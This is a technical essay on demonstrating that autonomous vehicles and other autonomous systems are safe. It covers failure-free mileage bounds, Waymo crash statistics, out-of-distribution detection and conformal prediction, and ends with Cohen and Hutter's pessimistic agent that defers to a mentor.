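The bound assumes independent trials, but a hazard nobody has thought of may affect every car at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* is about how robotaxis will cope with power outages, floods, snowstorms and earthquakes. If 200 cars cover 11.6 million kilometres in a year when the city has no major power outage, their record amounts to a single one-year trial for outages. It shows that outages probably happen less than three times a year, but it provides no evidence of what the cars would do in one.

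The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. After a software update, engineers can count the old kilometres only if they assume the new version is at least as safe. If they release a version every month and the fleet drives a million kilometres a month, a month without collisions shows, on its own, only that the current version averages at least 333,000 kilometres between collisions.

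Finally, the test has to represent the conditions in which people will use the car. In 2017 Volvo began testing a driving system in Australia that its designers had trained to recognise and predict large animals such as deer and elk. According to the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), the system could not handle the movements of kangaroos, which account for 90% of Australian collisions between animals and vehicles. No amount of failure-free driving in Sweden would have revealed this problem. More generally, Dietterich (2025) explains in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that theory guarantees the accuracy of learned components only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. For other inputs, the error can be arbitrarily large.

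### Needing less data

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists several proposals for reducing the mileage, including simulation, tests focused on dangerous scenarios, and measurements of near-collisions, each of which replaces some of the driving with an assumption.

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record, offers a way to extrapolate from them. Engineers record the time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Suppose they call anything below 1.5 seconds a near miss, and let Y be the number of seconds by which a near miss falls below that threshold. If the threshold is extreme enough, the theory gives approximately

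P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A collision corresponds to y = 1.5. The table assumes 300 near misses in a million kilometres and a σ of 0.2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 3.5 billion km |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 6 million km |
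| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 0.9 million km |

After a test of only one million kilometres, the car meets the requirement of 3.85 million kilometres if the shape parameter is 0, but fails it if the parameter is 0.1. 300 near misses may not be enough to distinguish between these two values.

The method also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the process that produces near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes late, but less reasonable for objects that the camera never detects, because the car may hit one without an earlier near miss. A car can also fail to record a near miss. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of the car's way. The car records no problem because it stayed the required two metres away, although it would have come closer than that if the pedestrian had not moved.

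Simulation can produce rare events on purpose. Dietterich describes the usual technique. Engineers build a probability model P of normal operation and a second model Q in which harm is much more common. They simulate with Q and weight each harmful case s by P(s)/Q(s) to correct for its increased frequency. If an event has a probability of one in a million under P and one in 100 under Q, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. He cites a study of a runway detector in which 57.2% of the chosen samples fell in regions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6% of samples drawn in the ordinary way. The correction depends on the accuracy of P. If P gives kangaroos on the road a probability of zero, the simulation either leaves them out or gives them zero weight.

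Engineers can also build the car with two sensing systems, each able to prevent an accident when the other fails. If the two fail independently, engineers can test each one against a much looser limit than the whole car has to meet. Suppose the car may overlook at most one pedestrian in 100 million. Testing that directly takes 300 million encounters without a miss. If the camera and the radar each overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, independently of each other, the car just meets the limit, and 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to test each sensor.

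But engineers also have to show that the failures are independent. If the radar misses 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the car overlooks one in a million, a hundred times too many. To show by testing that the radar misses no more than one in 10,000 of those pedestrians, the engineers need 30,000 cases in which the camera fails and the radar does not. At one camera failure in 10,000 encounters, that takes 300 million encounters, the same number as before. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software in 1993. Redundancy can still make the car much safer, and physical reasons for expecting a radar and a camera to fail differently are some evidence of independence. How much testing the engineers can avoid depends on those reasons, which are weakest for objects that neither design team had in mind.

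### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers have usually done proofs, simulations and track tests before a car goes on the road, and a safety assessment ought to use that evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include it, but requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets our engineering goal", and uses the least favourable prior that fits it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the method to deaths per mile.

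Let ε be the failure rate that the engineers aimed for, θ their confidence that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that they want to rule out with confidence c. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The distance they need without a failure is then

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

The method reduces the collision-free distance a car needs only if engineers are already fairly confident. If p is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, ε is a goal ten times better, and c is 95%, the car needs 11.6 million kilometres when no prior is used. A prior confidence of 90% reduces this to 3.2 million, but a prior confidence of 50% raises it slightly, to 12.6 million.

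The paper also calculates how much more driving a single failure would require. Suppose everyone agrees that the true rate cannot be below one collision per 385 million kilometres, and the car has a collision just as it completes its 3.2 million. It must then reach a total of about 21 million kilometres without another collision. A collision would be so unlikely for an excellent car that it is strong evidence the car is a poor one, which removes the advantage of the prior.

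The prior confidence must apply to the car on real roads, so the remaining 10% must cover every hazard the engineers failed to imagine. A proof or a simulation cannot establish this confidence by itself because, as Smith argued, it concerns only a model. A company's record with earlier cars may be better evidence if the new car and its surroundings are similar enough to the earlier ones.

### Known and unknown scenarios

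The international standard ISO 21448 covers accidents in which nothing in the car has broken but the design was inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera works as specified but mistakes a person for a bag. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces these risks to open environments and the complexity of systems that use AI. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
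|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a lit crosswalk, and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | The car meets an oddly shaped trailer that nobody tested, and passes it correctly | The car takes the raised edge of a hole for a bag |

"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) uses a more practical criterion, under which a condition is unknown if the developers did not test the vehicle against it. Kangaroos were therefore an unknown scenario for a system tested only in Sweden, even though they are familiar to people in Australia.

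For known unsafe scenarios, developers can improve the design or exclude the conditions from the operational design domain. Under the standard, they should also search for unknown unsafe scenarios and show that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. Gansch and Adee describe the aim as "sufficient reduction". Engineers can work on each scenario once it is found, but nobody knows how many are left.

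*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that developers must determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, even though they cannot anticipate every such case, particularly when one may be a small change in a patch of an image. Rare cases are not necessarily difficult, which is why the table has an unknown safe area. Counting failures on the road meets part of this demand. If a fleet drives 11.6 million kilometres without a collision, and the assumptions behind the count hold, the unknown unsafe scenarios together cannot plausibly cause more than one collision per 3.85 million kilometres.

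### Many rare surprises

A count also reveals individual causes, which engineers can then fix. Koopman (2018), a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that these fixes may do little to improve safety. In his example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the developers see about 1% of them, and fixing every one they see raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

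Both worlds produce about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the failure rate does not distinguish them. But nearly every kind of surprise recurs in the first world, while about 990 kinds occur exactly once in the second. A Good-Turing estimate would detect this difference.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives a related explanation for slow progress: dangerous events are rare, and traffic can vary in very many ways. Its statement that autonomous vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers is out of date for at least one fleet.

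Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix also covered 99 similar kinds, the developers in the second world could remove most of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman does expect generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations to help. He claims that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could be impossible to complete if the real world has enough rare surprises. His slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the example alone does not show which world we live in.

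### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024.

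| Outcome | Crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 |
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS) | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.63 | 4.06 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the rates in the last row come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The intervals are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. They cover only chance variation and assume that crashes are independent.

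The human figures in Waymo's comparison come from police records for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road, which excludes freeways. Waymo weights them toward the areas where it drives most but does not adjust them for the time of day. Neither set of figures includes much driving in snow. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

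IIHS had to make a different adjustment, because companies report scrapes that most people would not. Its researchers judged case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless companies had reported 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on, and the researchers kept 22% of them. On that basis, Waymo's vehicles crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, 35% less often in San Francisco and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

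The human drivers in both comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics also object that the human fleet contains many old cars, so the difference mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It does not affect the finding that replacing the average driver on these streets with a Waymo car would reduce injuries.

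The evidence about ordinary crashes on these streets is strong, because two analyses with different methods agree on the direction and the differences are much larger than chance would explain. Even the upper end of the interval for serious injuries is about 85% below the human rate. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

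Deaths are still too rare to compare. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. By the rule of 3/n, even 271 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national average.

The record also limits how often Koopman's surprises could be causing serious injuries. If the fleet had met one every million miles and each had caused a serious injury, it would have had about 271 such crashes instead of three. Taken together, the rare hazards that remain on these streets and seriously injure somebody probably occur less than once in 30 million miles. But the record doesn't show what kinds of hazards remain. In 271 million miles, a fleet would meet fewer than 0.3% of the kinds that each occur once in 100 billion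 miles. If driverless cars drove all of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, each of those kinds would occur about 30 times a year. Koopman's argument was about how fast testing can improve a car, and a car with a low crash rate may still improve slowly from here on.

Infobae reports that Koopman said aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down real-world edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of such cases. On that view, the crash rates partly reflect the work of people who assist the cars remotely, and the rates might rise if those people had too many cars to help at once.

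A failure that affects many cars at once could stay out of the statistics for years. Suppose that once a decade, on average, a fault affects the whole fleet and causes 100 serious crashes. The fleet recently added 50 million miles in three months, or about 200 million a year, so this fault would add 0.05 serious crashes per million miles in the long run. That is five times the published rate, though still well below the rate for human drivers. Yet there would be a 61% chance that five years of data included none of these crashes.

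Like test results, operating experience may not apply to new cities or new software. By Clubic's count, Waymo now operates in 15 cities, ten more than the published comparison covers, and its software changed over the years in which it drove the 271 million miles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that developers must expect to find gaps in their requirements after deployment and keep updating vehicles throughout their lives. It cites the safety standard UL 4600, which requires feedback from the field. The advice is sound, but each such update also makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current car. Waymo says that it relies on a safety case, rather than crash rates, to establish whether a version is safe enough to release, and that crash rates measure the effect on road safety afterwards.

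## Can a system tell that it has left what it knows?

Test results and crash records apply to conditions like those in which they were collected. A car that could detect a change in conditions could slow down or stop when its record no longer applied. Engineers build out-of-distribution detectors for this purpose. A detector computes an anomaly score for each input, which estimates how much the input differs from the data used to train and test the system, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

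### How detectors compute a score

The simplest detectors use the system's own confidence. A neural network that classifies images computes a number ℓₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The detector raises an alarm if the network's highest class probability is low. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons not to rely on this. Networks are trained to produce correct answers rather than accurate probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 99.9% is not necessarily more reliable than one with 95%. The probabilities of the listed classes also have to add up to one, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". Developers cannot simply add such a class, because they have no data that represent everything it would have to cover.

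Suppose a plastic bag produces logits of 8 for "bag" and 3 for "person", while the raised edge of a hole produces 5 and 0. The probability of "bag" is 99.3% in both cases, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. A detector that uses the highest logit (8 for the bag, 5 for the hole) could distinguish them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) defines unknown unknowns as cases in which a model is highly confident but wrong, so an alarm for low confidence misses all of them.

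Other detectors measure how far a new input is from the training examples, using the nearest one or the average of several. A related method estimates the probability density P of the training data and scores an input x as −log P(x), so rarer inputs score higher. Two photographs of the same bag in different light may differ in nearly every pixel, so engineers usually compare features, which are numbers (often about a thousand) that the network computes just before the logits. Dietterich (2021) notes that distance methods need a good measure of distance, and that irrelevant features can distort it.

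Engineers can also train several networks for the same task and measure how much their answers differ. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and may disagree on others. If five networks estimate the chance that a person is present at 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 90%, the average is 42% and the standard deviation is 28 percentage points, which is a good reason for an alarm. According to Rudner and Toner, this method often works well in practice, but all the networks may give the same wrong answer. If all five classify the hole as a bag with 99% confidence, the standard deviation is zero and the system has no disagreement to trigger an alarm.

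Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary streets, it should rebuild streets well and unfamiliar scenes badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as a score for unfamiliarity. An early example in Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) is Pomerleau's self-driving van NavLab, whose network predicted both the steering angle and the camera image. A poor copy of the image was a reason to distrust the steering angle. If the compressed version can hold too much, the network learns to copy any image, including one of a hole. Engineers must therefore limit how much it holds, and according to the slides, "very few people can get this to work".

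The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an experiment Dietterich reports, a network learned 80 of 100 classes of small photographs, and the other 20 served as unfamiliar inputs. A detector using the network's highest logit scored 0.72, and one using its highest probability scored 0.67. Two methods based on distance in the network's features scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. In other experiments, the highest-logit detector scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

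These results date from 2020 to 2022, but simple methods have held up. *Open-Insect*, a 2025 benchmark, compared 38 methods for detecting insect species absent from the training data, and simple methods applied to an already trained network remained a strong baseline.

### What the features leave out

The distance methods performed poorly because a network that learns to separate known classes moves their images away from the centre of the feature space. Most images of new classes stay near the centre, where they do not look like outliers, and others land among the known classes.

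Dietterich's "familiarity hypothesis" is that new objects lower the network's highest logit because they activate fewer of the features it has learned, not because the network responds to what is new about them. To test this, researchers blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features became less active. Features that respond to the presence of a familiar part accounted for most of the highest logit, as the hypothesis predicts.

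On this account, an elephant with wings still counts as an elephant and raises no alarm, because the wings remove no familiar feature. Similarly, a lorry with a ladder sticking out two metres behind it may look like any other lorry to an autonomous car. A parked van that hides half of a pedestrian can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because it removes familiar features.

Dietterich disagrees with Manheim and argues that this dependence on learned features prevents anyone from proving safety in an open world. If a hole and a bag produce exactly the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. He accepts that existing density estimators can detect new things if the features separate them from known ones, but he thinks nobody can guarantee that separation.

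The features a classifier learns can be inadequate for detecting new kinds of object, as field work on freshwater insects showed. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds of insect, and a classifier trained on them was about 90% accurate. There are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide. In 2011, a simple estimate put the error rate for detecting new kinds at 20%, meaning that the detector would miss a fifth of the new insects and wrongly flag a fifth of the known ones. The classifier had learned only the features it needed to tell the 54 kinds apart.

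Dietterich advises training on as much known variation as possible, as developers of foundation models (very large networks trained on broad data) do. Such a network may have the right features to distinguish a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, from every known vehicle even if it has never processed a picture of one. He calls this improvement revolutionary. Broad training makes missing features less likely, but it does not guarantee that none are missing.

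### Outside the domain, the data or the learning

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why a car might fail to read a traffic sign.

| Reason | Example | What engineers can change |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is outside the operational design domain | A Chinese sign, in a car developed for Europe | Where people use the car, or the domain itself |
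| It is inside the domain, but the data hardly cover it | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | The training data |
| The data cover it, but the network did not learn it | A sign the network missed because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score | The network or its training |

The examples come from Hodge and colleagues, and the last column follows from those examples. A detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs may flag the Chinese sign and the rare one. It is likely to miss the sign that the network failed to learn, because similar images were in the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that locate objects in images. Such a system can overlook a pedestrian without warning, and out-of-distribution methods identify unfamiliar inputs but do not directly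 predict such failures.

Hodge and colleagues suggest that a "wrapper", a separate algorithm around the network, can be designed to catch familiar inputs that lead to wrong answers. The wrapper's predictions are independent of the network's. A "filter", which is part of the network, needs less computing but depends on how well the network works.

An input can also look entirely familiar and still be outside the domain. If a company excludes a district because its map of the area is out of date, the streets there may look like all the others. A satellite position is then more useful than a novelty detector. Similarly, a clock is more useful for a car that is allowed to drive only by day.

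Changes in the data can be equally hard to detect. Let x be the input and y the correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same, as when engineers train a camera system on daytime images and use it at night. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. If a town decides that a flashing amber light now means "stop", the correct response changes but the images don't, so a detector that examines only x can't detect the shift.

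### The ICLR 2026 study

Banerjee and Gupta (2026) make a related claim about physical behaviour in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue that situations absent from development and testing, which appear only in use, change how a system's variables affect one another over time (its dynamics) without shifting the distribution of the data.

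Suppose a drone receives commands to turn left and right equally often, and its turn rate is normally 0.5 times the command. After a fault, the turn rate is −0.5 times the command. The recorded turn rates have the same distribution as before, but the drone now turns the wrong way every time.

Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an unsigned summary of the study, gives the formal definition of an unknown unknown. The sensor readings X follow dX/dt = f(X, ω, t), where ω is a list of coefficients. An unknown unknown occurs when ω changes but the distribution of readings during a window of time stays about the same as usual, whereas in a conventional anomaly only the distribution changes.

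This definition is much narrower than the usual meaning of "unknown unknown". A kangaroo on the road changes the camera images, so it would count as a conventional anomaly here even if no designer had thought of kangaroos. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) had used the term for any situation in operation that designers and testers had not allowed for, in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*.

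The claim that the data do not shift applies only to the distribution of individual readings. In the drone example, the distribution of turn rates stays the same, but the distribution of pairs of command and turn rate changes. If the distribution of entire recordings stayed the same, no method could detect the fault from them. Some of the earlier detectors that Banerjee and Gupta tested examine sequences, so the poor results of those detectors are an experimental finding and do not follow from the definition.

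The study introduces eight benchmarks. Their training data include conventional anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and their test data include both. According to Paper Notes, six are simulations of drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery, and the other two are real recordings of a blocked drug-delivery tube and of epileptic seizures. Seizures are familiar to doctors and count as unknown unknowns here only because the researchers kept them out of the detector's training data.

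Banerjee and Gupta also criticise how earlier studies scored their detectors. These studies often report F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Many studies use "point adjustment", in which flagging one reading in an anomalous stretch counts as flagging every reading in it. Suppose 5% of readings are anomalous, in stretches of 100, and a useless detector flags 1% of all readings at random. Its precision is 5%, its recall 1% and its F1 below 2%. But it flags at least one reading in 63% of the stretches, so with point adjustment its recall rises to 63%, its precision to 77% and its F1 to 70%.

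Researchers also tune the alarm threshold on the labelled test data, which operators cannot do for an event that has not happened yet. Banerjee and Gupta show that with both practices, fixed calculations without any training can match or beat the trained detectors. One such calculation only compares the mean, spread and skewness of each window with those of a window of training data. Without these practices, the existing methods did much worse on the eight benchmarks. Cho, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise complain in *Structured Temporal Causality for Interpretable Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* that the prevailing methods detect only fragments of anomalous stretches and that their performance is overstated.

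Banerjee and Gupta's own method, SPIE-AD, monitors the coefficients instead of the readings. It divides the training data into windows and finds an equation with few terms that reproduces each window. With three variables and no powers above squares, there are ten candidate terms, and most of their coefficients are set to zero. A neural network then adjusts the remaining coefficients within fixed limits until the simulated readings match the real ones. For a new window with coefficients ω, the score is

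ρ(ω) = (1/m) Σᵢ ωᵢ · ω,

the average product of ω with the coefficients ωᵢ of m training windows. The method raises an alarm if ρ falls outside a range calculated from other training windows. In the drone example, ρ is normally 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and after the fault it is −0.25.

In this formula, a coefficient that is zero in every training window contributes nothing to ρ, whatever its value in the new window. A fault that introduces an entirely new force will therefore trigger an alarm only if it also changes the estimates of other coefficients.

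Paper Notes reports F1 scores for six of the eight benchmarks, all without point adjustment.

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 94.2% | 64.3% |
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 96.5% | 36.0% |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin delivery) | 91.5% | 13.8% |
| Medtronic (real blocked tube) | 70.0% | 57.9% |
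| Epilepsy (real seizures) | 69.0% | 33.1% |

The method did best on all eight benchmarks and on six other real data sets. Its results on real recordings are less impressive than those from simulation. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 70% means that the detector misses three in ten anomalous readings and that three in ten alarms are false. Banerjee and Gupta designed the method and the benchmarks, so the results need independent confirmation. The method suits systems that a short equation can describe, which include a drone in flight but probably not a crowd of pedestrians.

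### What conformal prediction guarantees

SPIE-AD calculates its range for ρ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded cases in which software predicted where a pedestrian would be two seconds later. They sort the errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres. If the next case comes from the same process as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres. In general, with n cases and a permitted failure rate α, the engineers take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the probability that a new error is no larger is at least 1 − α.

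The argument does not depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the software is, though worse software gets a wider range. But the 95% is an average over all situations. If 90% of the cases occur by day, the range might hold for 96% of those and only 86% of the cases at night.

The guarantee fails when the process changes. Suppose a concert ends, people hurry across the road, and the typical error doubles. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range of 0.8 metres now holds in only 67% of cases, although the software still reports 95%. If engineers anticipate the concert, they can collect cases from similar evenings and recalculate the range. Rudner and Toner argue that people often cannot detect when the assumption fails. They add that every application they discuss where models tend to fail would violate the method's standard assumptions.

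For a detector such as SPIE-AD, conformal prediction limits false alarms. At least 1 − α of the normal windows should fall inside the range, as long as normal operation does not change. Conformal prediction does not limit how many new situations the detector misses.

### When detection can be learned

To keep false alarms rare, a detector has to accept most familiar inputs. If all the unfamiliar inputs resemble the ones it accepts, it will miss every one of them, and developers cannot rule this out from training data that contain only familiar inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm can learn to come close to the best possible detector, however much data it gets. The paper also gives conditions that make learning possible by restricting what the unfamiliar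 inputs may be like.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) obtains a guarantee on the detection rate by assuming an upper limit on the share of new inputs, which it calls "aliens" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The basic idea is to compare a clean set of data with an unlabelled set that contains some aliens. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the clean set and 2.9% of the mixed set, and at most 1% of the mixed set are aliens. If d is the share of aliens it flags and exactly 1% are aliens, then

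0.029 = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 d,

which gives d = 92%. If there are fewer aliens, d must be higher to explain the same difference, so 92% is the lowest value consistent with these rates.

The engineers never have to identify an alien, but they need a lot of data if aliens are rare. To estimate d to within about ten percentage points, they need roughly 160,000 inputs in each set if 1% of the mixed set are aliens, and about 1.6 billion if 0.01% are. The result applies only to future aliens that resemble those in the mixed set.

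### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if new situations are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of new situations and flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one situation in 10,000 is new. Among a million situations, 100 are new, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about one in 500.

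This example assumes a very good detector. Its AUROC would be 0.99 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both followed normal distributions with the same spread. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91, the upper end of Dietterich's range for the highest logit, would flag about 40% of familiar inputs when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

For half its alarms to be right, the detector in the example would have to catch 95% of new situations while flagging only about one ordinary situation in 10,500. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more new situations. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one. Slowing slightly 50,000 times in a million situations may be tolerable, but making an emergency stop that often is not.

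The absence of an alarm is more informative. It lowers the chance that a situation is new from one in 10,000 to about one in 190,000. A count of alarms can also reveal a lasting change that a single alarm could not. In 1,000 independent ordinary situations, the detector should raise about 50 alarms and will almost never raise 100 by chance. But consecutive video frames are far from independent, so one odd-looking lorry can set off dozens of alarms.

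### A system outside its limits, or a wrong model of them

An alarm can correctly signal a problem without identifying its cause. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that distinguish a system outside its operating envelope (the conditions in which it can work as required) from one whose model misrepresents that envelope. They note that neither out-of-distribution detection nor runtime monitoring is designed to identify when a model no longer reflects the system or its environment.

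Suppose a car's model assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s² or more on any dry or wet road, and its operational design domain excludes ice. From 20 m/s, it should then stop within 40 metres. One night it brakes at only 2 m/s² and needs 100 metres. If the road is icy, the car has left its domain, but the model and the proofs based on it still hold for dry and wet roads. If the road is merely wet and the brakes are worn, the car is still within its domain, but the braking assumption is wrong. Proofs that rely on that assumption then no longer apply, even on streets where the car has driven safely for years.

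A camera-based detector may flag the ice if it looks unusual, but worn brakes do not change the images. A runtime monitor that measures braking raises the same alarm for both. SPIE-AD comes closer to what Leahy and colleagues want because it compares the system's present dynamics with its earlier ones. But ice and worn brakes could lower the same coefficient, so this comparison may not distinguish them.

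The car could tell the two causes apart by testing its brakes on a dry, empty stretch of road. Normal braking there would point to ice, and weak braking would point to a brake fault. Leahy and colleagues want verified software that can identify the causes of anomalies and, if necessary, direct extra actions like this test. The brake test gives the right answer only if the real cause is one of the two already listed.

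## What should a system do when it does not know?

A car that suddenly brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 5 may be unable to tell whether the cause is ice or worn brakes, because it has no dry, empty stretch of road on which to test them. It still has to drive on, slow down or stop. Designers can prepare for this by giving the car a decision rule that allows for several explanations at once. They can also give it a fallback behaviour for when it can no longer carry out its task as intended.

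### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible explanations. The agent starts with a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards (between 0 and 1) that would follow any sequence of actions. It gives each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each decision, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

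Suppose a car comes to a flooded street and has three models of it, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The table gives the expected reward of each action under each model.

| Action | Shallow water (0.90) | Deep water (0.07) | Road washed away (0.03) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through at normal speed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Drive through slowly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
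| Take a detour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A planner that averages over the models drives through at normal speed. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps "shallow water" and "deep water", whose probabilities add up to 0.97, and ignores the possibility that the road has washed away. The worst-case values are then 0.4 at normal speed, 0.7 at low speed and 0.6 for the detour, so the car drives through slowly. With β at 0.98, the agent keeps all three models and takes the detour.

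Ignoring the least probable models can make the agent less cautious than an averaging planner. Suppose that in the night scene, "bag" has a probability of 0.97 and "person" 0.03. Driving on has an average loss of 30 and braking a loss of 5, so an averaging planner brakes. An agent with β set to 0.95 keeps only "bag" and drives on. If a single model predicted that three in 100 such objects are people, the agent would include that risk and brake. β therefore has to be very close to one if rare hazards are spread over separate models.

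Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that designers already trust. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It works out the reward X that this mentor would get in this world and compares it with Y, its own worst-case reward. The mentor takes over if

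X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number, or if Y is zero. In the flood example with all three models kept, Y is 0.6. If the agent is sure that the mentor would drive through at normal speed, X is 0.9 whenever it draws "shallow water". With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in one of the paper's examples, the agent then defers 15% of the time, or 13.5% overall. Each time the mentor drives through, the agent learns from the result.

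### What the agent's theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns one half, and the mentor picks each with equal probability. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and they note that the total shortfall can't be bounded in general, because some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover.

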